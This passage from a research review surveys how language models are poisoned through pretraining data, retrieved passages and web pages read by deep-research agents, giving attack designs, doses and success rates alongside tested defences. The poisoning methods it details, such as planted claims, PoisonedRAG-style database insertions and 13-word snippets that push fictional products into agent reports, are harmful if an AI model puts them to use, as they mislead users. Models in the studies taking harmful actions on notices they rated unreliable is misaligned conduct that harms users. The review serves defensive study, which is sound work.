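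| 65M | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 60,000 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, planted text making up just 0.001% of the training tokens raised the 1.3B model's score by 11.2 points, and a hundred times as much raised it by only 19.0. This smallest share was still about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short passages of 50 tokens each. Its effect grew with model size, but so did the number of planted tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the increase.

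Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the 65M model kept about 40% of the rise and the two largest kept under 15%. At 0.001%, the 65M model kept about 60% and the 1.3B model about 21%. The remaining rises in the largest models are small and, with only 20 test passages per pair of rivals, could be mostly noise. When the planted passages were plain prose without question and answer labels, the 1.3B model scored 0.3 points below its clean counterpart after fine-tuning.

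Hu and colleagues saw the reverse with their command-running backdoor, which became more visible after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that chat examples contain plenty of balanced comparisons but nothing about a secret trigger. Another is that the team tested each pretrained model in the same format as its planted text but each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so some of the preference may remain but be harder to elicit.

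Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found more persistence in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, whose design Graf and colleagues adapted. They planted preferences in both factual and product comparisons, and their models still consistently favoured the promoted side after alignment training. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since the outcome may depend on the post-training recipe, and Graf and colleagues used only one.

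### Medical misinformation

Both of those experiments concerned matters of opinion or choice between close rivals. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical errors in The Pile, a popular open training dataset, and trained models on it. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical text made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical models.

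According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile mentions these topics over 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. In the first tests, the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material, and the models then produced more harmful content on other medical subjects too. The team then reduced the amount of poisoned text, and when it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information. Unpoisoned models also make medical mistakes, and TechSpot gives no error rate for one, so the 7% doesn't measure the effect of the poisoning.

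The small share is less surprising when measured against only the text on the same subject. If 60 topics account for 4.5% of documents, the average topic accounts for 0.075%. Misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the whole corpus would then be about 1.3% of the text on one such topic, assuming documents of similar length. The simple formula would still predict a small effect at that share. But most documents that mention a drug don't address the specific fact that a false article gets wrong, so the false version may be much more than 1.3% of the text that does.

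TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2's largest model, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. Unlike the backdoor experiments, the medical study does not show that a constant number of articles would be enough.

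TechSpot also reports that instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, failed to undo the damage. Given this and Zhang's result, it is unsafe to assume that ordinary post-training will remove planted claims, even though it did so in Graf's larger models.

### What correction repairs

A developer who discovers a false claim can train the model on the truth. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how far a planted falsehood affects what a model does, then tested how well training on the truth corrects it. They trained models on false statements, such as a wrong capital for France, and matching models on true statements in the same positions, because additional training can damage a model whether or not the text is true. In one model, accuracy on a broad knowledge benchmark fell by 4.39 points after training on false capitals, only 0.31 points more than after training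 on true ones.

After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, eight models preferred the wrong capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The models also played a guessing game with eight cities, including the right capital and the planted one. A fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and then picked the city that best fit the answers. Training on the false statements raised the rate of picking the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

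Part of the gap comes from the design, because the true and planted cards differ on four of the seven questions and the planted card usually wins only if the model follows the falsehood on at least three of them. But the model's answers were inconsistent even before the program combined them. On a single question separating the two cities, the smallest model favoured the planted side 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27% to 29% for clean models. A model can apparently learn to complete a false sentence without reliably using the falsehood elsewhere.

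Further training on clean text that did not mention the affected countries did not remove the false answers. In one test, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the correct facts succeeded by the usual measure, with the models again preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. However, their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing at random among eight cards. Clean models given the same corrective training scored 88.4%.

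That failure comes from only three runs of one kind of model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers added false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, corrected models scored 82.7%. In other model families, corrective training made even the clean models play worse, so those tests provide little evidence about poisoning.

The same researchers also used real misinformation from Facebook posts, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The team trained a model on 100 passages of this misinformation, which made up 1.76% of a small training run of 256,000 tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings.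 The model said there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that referred to arson arrests but gave the correct count of 24 produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages that described charges correctly but gave the inflated count never produced it. A check for the wrong number would therefore miss many of the false answers.

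A false claim can be harder to correct when more training documents contain it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares false facts stated in a model's prompt with ones trained into it through 10,000 synthetic documents each. Models held on to the trained-in falsehoods better when a user argued back over several turns.

### State media as a very large footprint

Governments that control their media put far more than 10,000 documents on the web. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examine how this material affects models. They do not assume that governments have deliberately targeted language models so far. Their evidence is about the effect of large volumes of text and is much less relevant to small amounts.

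The argument draws on six studies, five of them about China. In the first, the researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an official study app, then searched for overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

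By the reasoning about competition, these higher percentages matter more than the 1.64%. The state raises them by adding its own text on a subject and by censoring critical text that would have competed with it, so a larger share of what remains takes the state's side.

The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on this material. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

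In the third study, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 scripted news articles, then gave it ordinary English fine-tuning. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The base model called China an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that it was one. Other state-controlled news on similar topics and ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, but by less, so only part of the shift came from the scripting.

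The 6,400 articles were a small amount of text next to Llama 2's original training data, but that data included very little Chinese, and the scripted news was the only text the model was trained on during the experiment. The articles also came last, when training has the most influence on a model's answers. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese, though answers in English shifted too.

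The team used that pattern to test commercial models, whose training data is secret. If state media is influencing these models, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, with each pair translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that were not about China. Using a language model as the judge, the team found the same tendency in other OpenAI and Anthropic models. They also found it in the fifth study, which used questions from real users.

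The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The pattern was absent in answers about the United States or China in the same languages, which makes a general tendency toward politeness in some languages a less likely explanation.

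The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. The same team's *Model Audit* later repeated several of the studies with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. This time, a panel of models judged the answers, and the team excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which were over a fifth of the total for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

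The team's *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the state media phrases. Some of that increase may come from an instruction to continue the text without comment, which only the newer models received. A looser matching rule also raised the counts, but the team applied it to both old and new models.

### What filters can recognise

State-scripted news is hard to filter out because it reads like other news. Excluding government websites would miss most of it, since only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites. To filter out the rest by source, a developer would have to trace the wording back to its origin, as Waight and colleagues did using the scripts.

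Graf and colleagues propose several defences against claims planted in comments, but did not test any of them. Developers could strip out all comments before training, which would be simple but would also remove a lot of honest discussion. They could instead filter comments separately from the main text, since current filters mostly judge a page as a whole. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post.

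Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. This defends well against backdoors but poorly against planted claims. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages containing four kinds of planted text. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and verbatim repetition of instructions in 1.0%. In examples meant to bypass safety rules, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, which would usually leave the backdoor without a trigger. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

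Filters could instead look for machine-written text, since anyone planting thousands of documents will probably generate them. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts implanted through synthetic documents, offers some evidence that this could work. A Llama model rated many of the documents as highly likely to be machine-made. It still adopted their claims when the researchers trained it on them, so recognising such text protects a model only if the developer removes the documents before training. Such a filter would also remove harmless synthetic text, which developers often want, and would miss false claims that people wrote themselves.

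The last chance to catch a planted claim is in the model's output. Alber and colleagues built a checker that compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In their test, it caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate with precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful), was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The method also needs a trustworthy database of facts, which is easier to build for drug interactions than for questions such as whether Boeing makes better planes than Airbus.

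## How a retrieved passage can override what a model has learned

A false claim often faces much weaker competition in a retrieved passage than in a training corpus, provided that the passage reaches the model's context. In the corpus, the claim competes with every other document on its subject, while in the context it competes only with a few other passages and whatever the model learned in training.

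### From a question to a few passages

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. An encoder, a neural network much smaller than the model that writes the answer, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it into a better search query, and then makes an embedding of that too. It scores every passage against the query, for instance by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

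score = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ

Here the *q*'s make up the query's embedding and the *t*'s make up the passage's. The system keeps the passages with the highest scores. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, to pick the best few. The system puts the selected passages into the context with the question, and the model writes its answer. Scoring and reranking both select for relevance without checking whether a passage is true.

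In a hypothetical example, a database holds a million passages of equal length, and one of them makes a false claim about the subject of a question. The first search keeps 50 passages, and the reranker keeps five of those.

| Stage | Passages left | Share that the planted passage makes up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole database | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the first search | 50 | 2% |
| After reranking | 5 | 20% |

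The planted passage is one of a million in the database but one of only five that the model reads, so its share grows 200,000-fold when the system discards the rest. If the operator added nine million passages on unrelated subjects, the planted passage's share of the database would fall to a tenth of its previous level, but it would still be a fifth of what the model reads. If the reranker had placed it sixth, the model would not have read it.

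### When a passage contradicts the weights

A false passage in a model's context can favor one answer while a fact stored in its weights favors another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work by Jin and colleagues (2024) on where this conflict occurs inside a model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some mainly bring in material from the context, while others mainly recall what the weights store.

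Early experiments seemed to disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they have learned. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in real passages and found that models kept to their learned answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to contradict the learned answers, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because the rest of a swapped passage still fits the original name. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models followed false passages less when the claim was far-fetched and when they had been more confident in their own answers.

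Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer 94% to 100% of the time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of famous ones. A few of the false sentences Llama rejected were absurd, such as the claim that an Assyrian king was the father of US senator Rand Paul.

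Without any passage, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so a model that follows a false sentence isn't always overriding something it knew. But in another version of the test, the prompt repeated the model's earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had got right, Claude on 93.2%, and Llama on 56.6%.

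How well known the fact was mattered more when the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn. The middle columns of the table show how often each model then switched to the false answer. The last column is from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

| Model | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
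|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

DeepSeek's figures in the middle columns are low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. The instruction mattered most for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, all five gave the false answer every time. Operators usually build retrieval systems to get answers based on the documents, so their prompts are probably closer to that instruction than to the warning.

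The warning may also work less well against a more plausible false passage. *Task Matters (2025)* found that models followed plausible false passages more than implausible ones when a question called for their own knowledge, but that plausibility made little difference when the task was to answer from the text. In Jeripity Venkata's summary of that work, a highly plausible false passage cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on own-knowledge questions from 89.2% to 33.7%. GPT-5.5 was much more resistant in the table, but it was tested there on a bare sentence with an explicit warning beside it.

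### Relevance and signs of reliability

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that language models relied heavily on a web page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

A model may act on a text even after rating it as unreliable. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organisations about payments, login details or schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools. For notices they had rated 3 or lower, the models still took the harmful action at rates ranging from 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B). When the researchers left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, so asking for a rating gave some protection.

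These rates are partly due to the models obeying the user. Without a direct request to act, the models took fewer harmful actions and fewer legitimate ones. The notices also reached the models directly instead of through a search. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can act on a notice even after saying they distrust it than of how often a retrieved notice would cause harm.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

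Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that a passage is wrong. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The researchers added helpful, irrelevant or misleading snippets averaging about 35 tokens.

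| Qwen3-8B was given | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Two misleading snippets | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| One helpful and one misleading snippet | 85.8% | 93.0% |

Misleading text seems to have removed most of the benefit of reasoning. Two misleading snippets lowered Qwen's score by 19 points with reasoning and 11 without it, though the reasoning version still scored slightly higher. Hunyuan scored about a point lower with reasoning than without it when both snippets were misleading. Zhao and colleagues conclude from Qwen's larger drop that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the reasoning version also had more correct answers to lose. One accurate snippet restored much of the benefit of reasoning, so these models could use good evidence when they had some.

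*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, a defence paper from February 2026, also includes a test of Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model. One planted document among five made the model give the planted answer to between 39% and 59% of questions, depending on the dataset. It is still unclear whether reasoning protects the best current models, because models of this size are far weaker and Jeripity Venkata, whose tests did include larger models, did not compare answers with and without reasoning.

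### PoisonedRAG and the size of the database

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) published the first widely cited measurement of the effect of planted text in a large database, in *PoisonedRAG*. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets, chose a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question in the dataset's database. The system retrieved five passages for each question. On Natural Questions, whose database held 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer 97% of the time. Across all three datasets and eight models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Creating the planted texts required no access to the search component or to the model that wrote the answers.

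Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database, and the contrast with the 97% success rate made the result famous. But on average about 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, so the model received almost no other text. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, only about a tenth were planted, and the success rate on another dataset, HotpotQA, fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for so small a share, probably because most of the other 45 passages did not answer the question.

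A larger database gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, almost eight times as many as before, the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions set was 95%. Installing a backdoor during pretraining can also take a near-constant number of documents, but the cause is simpler here, since a search discards unrelated passages however many there are.

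Accurate passages on the same subject protect against poisoned ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on GPT-4o-mini. They used only questions to which the system would not have given the planted answer without an attack, so the success rate equals the attack's effect. They then added accurate texts about the questions to the databases, first a moderate number and then a large one. The table shows results for the version of Zou and colleagues' attack that has no access to the search component.

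| Dataset | Original database | More accurate texts | Many more accurate texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |

In the original Natural Questions database, a search with no planted text usually returned only one passage with the correct answer. Adding accurate texts displaced planted ones from the top five results and gave the model more correct evidence. As in training, false claims are most effective on subjects with little other text. However, the attack least affected by the accurate texts still succeeded on 50% and then 20% of the Natural Questions set, down from 88%.

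The 62% in the table is also well below the original 97%. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because they used a different answering model, as PaLM 2 was no longer available to them. Of the ten more recent models they compared, Claude resisted planted claims best, but all ten were substantially vulnerable.

Zou and colleagues asked their poisoned database 1,000 questions that the planted texts did not target. The system retrieved planted text for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

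### What the success rates leave out

In all these database experiments, the researchers inserted the planted texts themselves. An outside attacker would first have to get the texts into the database, so the attacker's overall success rate would be the measured rate multiplied by the chance of inserting them. If one insertion attempt in ten succeeded, the 97% that Zou and colleagues measured would fall to 9.7%.

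Zou and colleagues defend leaving this step out by citing an estimate that someone could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and by pointing out that an insider could alter a company's private database. The chance of getting texts in will vary widely, and may be close to 1 for an employee with write access and close to 0 for a stranger facing a well-guarded collection.

The experiments also assume that the attacker can predict the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Zhang and colleagues found a bigger obstacle in longer conversations. There, the system rewrites each question using the earlier conversation, so it often fails to retrieve texts planted for the original wording.

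### One altered page among five

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2025)* describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when the retrieved planted texts outnumber the retrieved passages with the correct answer. That may hold for simple factual questions with good sources, but in other settings planted texts can steer the output even when they are a minority of the retrieved text.

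In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested the effect of altering one page for each of 247 queries. "GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI search systems will feature them. Each query came with five pages from Google's top results, one of which a language model had rewritten to include a false claim. The system split the pages into passages and gave the best 12 to one of three open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-35B or Llama-4-Scout.

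An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim outright and 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth. The average score was 55.7%, with little difference between the three models. This average includes half points for hedged answers, so it is not the share of answers that were simply false. The models also varied from query to query, and all three asserted the claim outright for only 17.2% of queries.

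As a control, the team also rewrote each page in the same promotional style but kept its facts intact. The models' answers stayed about as accurate as with the original pages, which indicates that the false content caused the effect, rather than the style alone. When an altered page came from an authoritative site such as Wikipedia or a government domain, the team replaced its address with one that looked like a blog or review site, so the results did not depend on a prestigious address.

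The altered page was one of five sources, the same share as in the invented example, yet it often decided the answer. One likely reason is that the other four pages, though accurate, may not cover the specific point that the altered page gets wrong, which leaves the model with only one source on that point. The benchmark does not measure how hard it would be to get the altered page among the five.

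*Architecture Matters (2026)* reports a successful attack with a far smaller share of planted text. Most of the systems it tested read one planted document alongside nine clean passages, but one used code to work through about 2,600 clean passages. That system was the most robust in the comparison, but the attack still succeeded on roughly a quarter of the answerable questions. The paper suggests that the clean passages may have diluted the planted document or that the code may have allowed better cross-checking, but its design can't separate these explanations. The planted document was about 0.04% of the passages available, but a system searching with code need not weight every passage equally, so the document's share of the text that mattered for an answer was probably much larger.

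### Defences in closed document collections

Developers often add a reranker to improve search results, and it can also remove planted text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two rerankers on ordinary documents only, and added a step that cancelled an advantage the planted texts had in the first search. On Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, this cut the success rate of Zou's attack from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with the other. The success rate of planted instructions fell much further than that of planted claims, from 67.2% to under 5%. Yang, Liang and colleagues also show that text written with rerankers in mind can get past them, so these reductions may not last.

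Filters that look for odd or garbled text do little, because a planted claim can be fluent. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. It lowered the success rate of Zou's attack only from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system produces its answer, lowered the rate to 5% and raised correct answers from 27% to 68%. *GuardRAG (2026)*, a newer defence that filters passages after retrieval, kept an attack's success rate at 0% to 8% on three datasets when GPT-4o wrote the answers.

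Changing how the model processes the passages seems to help less. The sparse-attention defence limits which parts of the text the model can connect. It lowered the attack's success rate from 39–59% to 18–40% when Qwen3-8B read five documents, one of them planted.

General-purpose safety filters are poorly suited to this problem because a false claim about a product or a medicine may contain nothing that looks offensive or dangerous. Zheng and colleagues tested three filters and found that the average score fell from 55.7% to 54.0% with Granite Guardian and to 52.5% with Llama Guard 3. The drop with Granite Guardian was not statistically significant. With Llama-4, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse for 74 queries and better for 57. The researchers attribute this to the filter sometimes removing clean passages that contradicted the false claim.

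The remaining filter, NeMo Self-Check, asks the answering model whether the retrieved passages support its draft. A draft that repeats a planted claim passes the check because a retrieved passage supports it. The filter lowered the average score for Gemma and Qwen from 56.2% to 51.1%. With Llama-4, the score fell to 0.4% only because the filter blocked nearly everything, including 98.4% of answers based on unaltered pages.

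Zheng and colleagues then trained their own detector on examples of altered and unaltered pages. The detector cut the score to 29.2% with almost no loss of answer quality. It did less well on pages that another model had altered under independently written instructions, lowering the score from 50.6% to 34.4%. They did not test it against anyone trying to evade it.

Operators can also warn the model, but it may then handle genuine information less well. In the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, a simple warning reduced the share of false notices on which Gemini-3.6-Flash took harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced the share of genuine notices on which it acted correctly from 89% to 48%. Similarly, a model told to trust its own knowledge would also reject a document that correctly updates something it learned in training.

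A system can avoid some of this risk by retrieving only when it needs to. Zhang and colleagues found that planted texts were much less effective against such systems, since they often never reached the model's context. The operator of a closed collection can also restrict who adds documents and fill gaps with accurate ones, which nobody can do for the whole open web.

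## Short insertions in web pages that search agents read

A deep-research agent answers a question by searching the open web many times and combining what it finds into a long report with citations. It splits the question into parts, writes its own search queries, and uses the results to decide what to search for next. OpenAI describes its Deep Research product as drawing on hundreds of online sources. The systems in most database experiments ran a single search and answered from a handful of passages.

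This variety might seem to protect an agent from planted text. A sentence on one page is a tiny part of everything the agent retrieves, and an outsider can't predict the queries, which change from run to run. But every extra search is also another chance to come across the planted page. If each of *n* searches independently had a probability *p* of returning it, then

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

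If searches were independent, a page that appears in 10% of them would have about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten searches. Real searches on one subject aren't independent, but an extra search can't make exposure less likely.

The variety helps less when the searches return the same pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that searches on many consumer topics keep returning the same few pages that ordinary users can add to. In their simulations, adding about 13 words to one such page was often enough to get a made-up product into the agent's report.

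### Searches that return the same pages

The team gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable subscription or finding brunch in Detroit, to three open-source agents. STORM simulates conversations between researchers with different perspectives, Co-STORM runs a discussion among several agents, and OmniThink expands a tree of ideas. All three got Google search results through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write their reports.

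User-generated content, meaning pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages the agents retrieved. More than half of it came from Reddit. To find out whether individual pages kept coming back, the team calculated each page's recurrence:

recurrence = (questions for which the agent retrieved the page) / (questions in the topic)

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink had 40 such pages in total, Co-STORM 54 and STORM 163. One YouTube video came up for all 11 questions in which OmniThink had to compare two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. (The agents read only the text that accompanies a video.)

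Those 11 questions were one question and ten rewordings of it. The team built the question set for every topic by rewording one to three starting questions. The result therefore shows that a user can't easily avoid a page by rewording a question, but it is weaker evidence about people who ask different questions about the same subject.

Recurrence may also be lower in systems that search differently. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown above them, and with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They ran the same query twice and measured the overlap between the two lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The three open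 agents used ordinary Google results, which were the most repeatable.

The pages that recur often differ between systems. Grossman and colleagues found overlaps of only 0.11 to 0.18 between the three Google systems. The open agents' sets of recurring user-generated pages overlapped by 0.125 to 0.204, although the agents used the same search service.

### What about 13 added words did

Zhang and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the search service to avoid putting false text on the live web. The program changed results only when a search returned a designated page, adding a short recommendation of a fictional product or service to that page's result.

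Reddit blocks the simple page downloads these agents use, so for a Reddit thread they usually see only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. The 13 added words made up about a third of the lengthened snippet. The table shows the results when the team altered one page per topic. Its last column gives the added words' median share of all the words the searches returned in runs with exposure.

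| Agent | Exposure | Conditional mention rate | Overall mention rate | Added words as share of retrieved words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 0.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 3.1% |

The overall rate is the product of the two rates before it. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31, so about 31% of its reports named the fictional item. The planted text accounts for all of these mentions, because the items did not exist and no report named one without exposure to it. STORM had the highest overall rate even though its conditional rate was slightly below Co-STORM's. STORM retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink, which probably gave the altered page more chances to appear.

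The conditional mention rate rises as the values in the last column fall. Co-STORM named the item most often after exposure, although the added words made up the smallest share of the text it retrieved. The difference seems to come from how each agent handles search results. Co-STORM put every altered snippet it retrieved into its notes, which it uses to write the final report. OmniThink passes on only the three chunks of text most similar to the subject of each section, which filtered out some of the planted text.

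According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted content in 38% to 51% of reports, but in the tables this is the range of conditional mention rates. Out of all reports, 22% to 37% named the item and 34% to 61% cited the altered page.

Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised overall mention rates to between 33% and 46%. Altering results from a whole forum community raised STORM's rate further, to 51.4%, but OmniThink's rate was 20.0%, slightly lower than with a single page.

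### Differences by topic and length

The conditional mention rate varied widely between topics. The table shows six of the 11, again with one altered page.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100.0% | 45.0% |
| Cancelling Comcast | 41.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
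| Comparing two vacuum cleaners | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposure |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a new roadside assistance company sounds ordinary, while an unknown cryptocurrency makes the model more sceptical. The rate for vacuum cleaners may simply be low because the question already names two products, so the answer is less likely to include a third. The agents were almost never exposed to the insertions on the two supplement topics, because few user-generated pages recurred in those searches.

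The team tested different lengths of planted text on the Comcast topic. With about 8 words, conditional mention rates were between 15% and 43%. With about 21 words, they were 100% for Co-STORM, 89% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink. Using about 131 words did not increase the rates. A single sentence was enough to produce most of the effect, at least when the agent saw little else from the page.

These figures are quite noisy. For the same topic and a length of about 13 words, Co-STORM's conditional mention rate was 72.2% in the length test but 41.2% in the main test. OmniThink's rates in the length test are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests each comes from about eight runs with exposure. The averages over all topics are more reliable than any single cell in the table above.

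### When the agent reads the whole page

Some commercial agents have their own crawlers and may read full pages instead of snippets. To approximate this, the team took complete Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The median thread had about 1,000 words. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Conditional mention rates were 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink.

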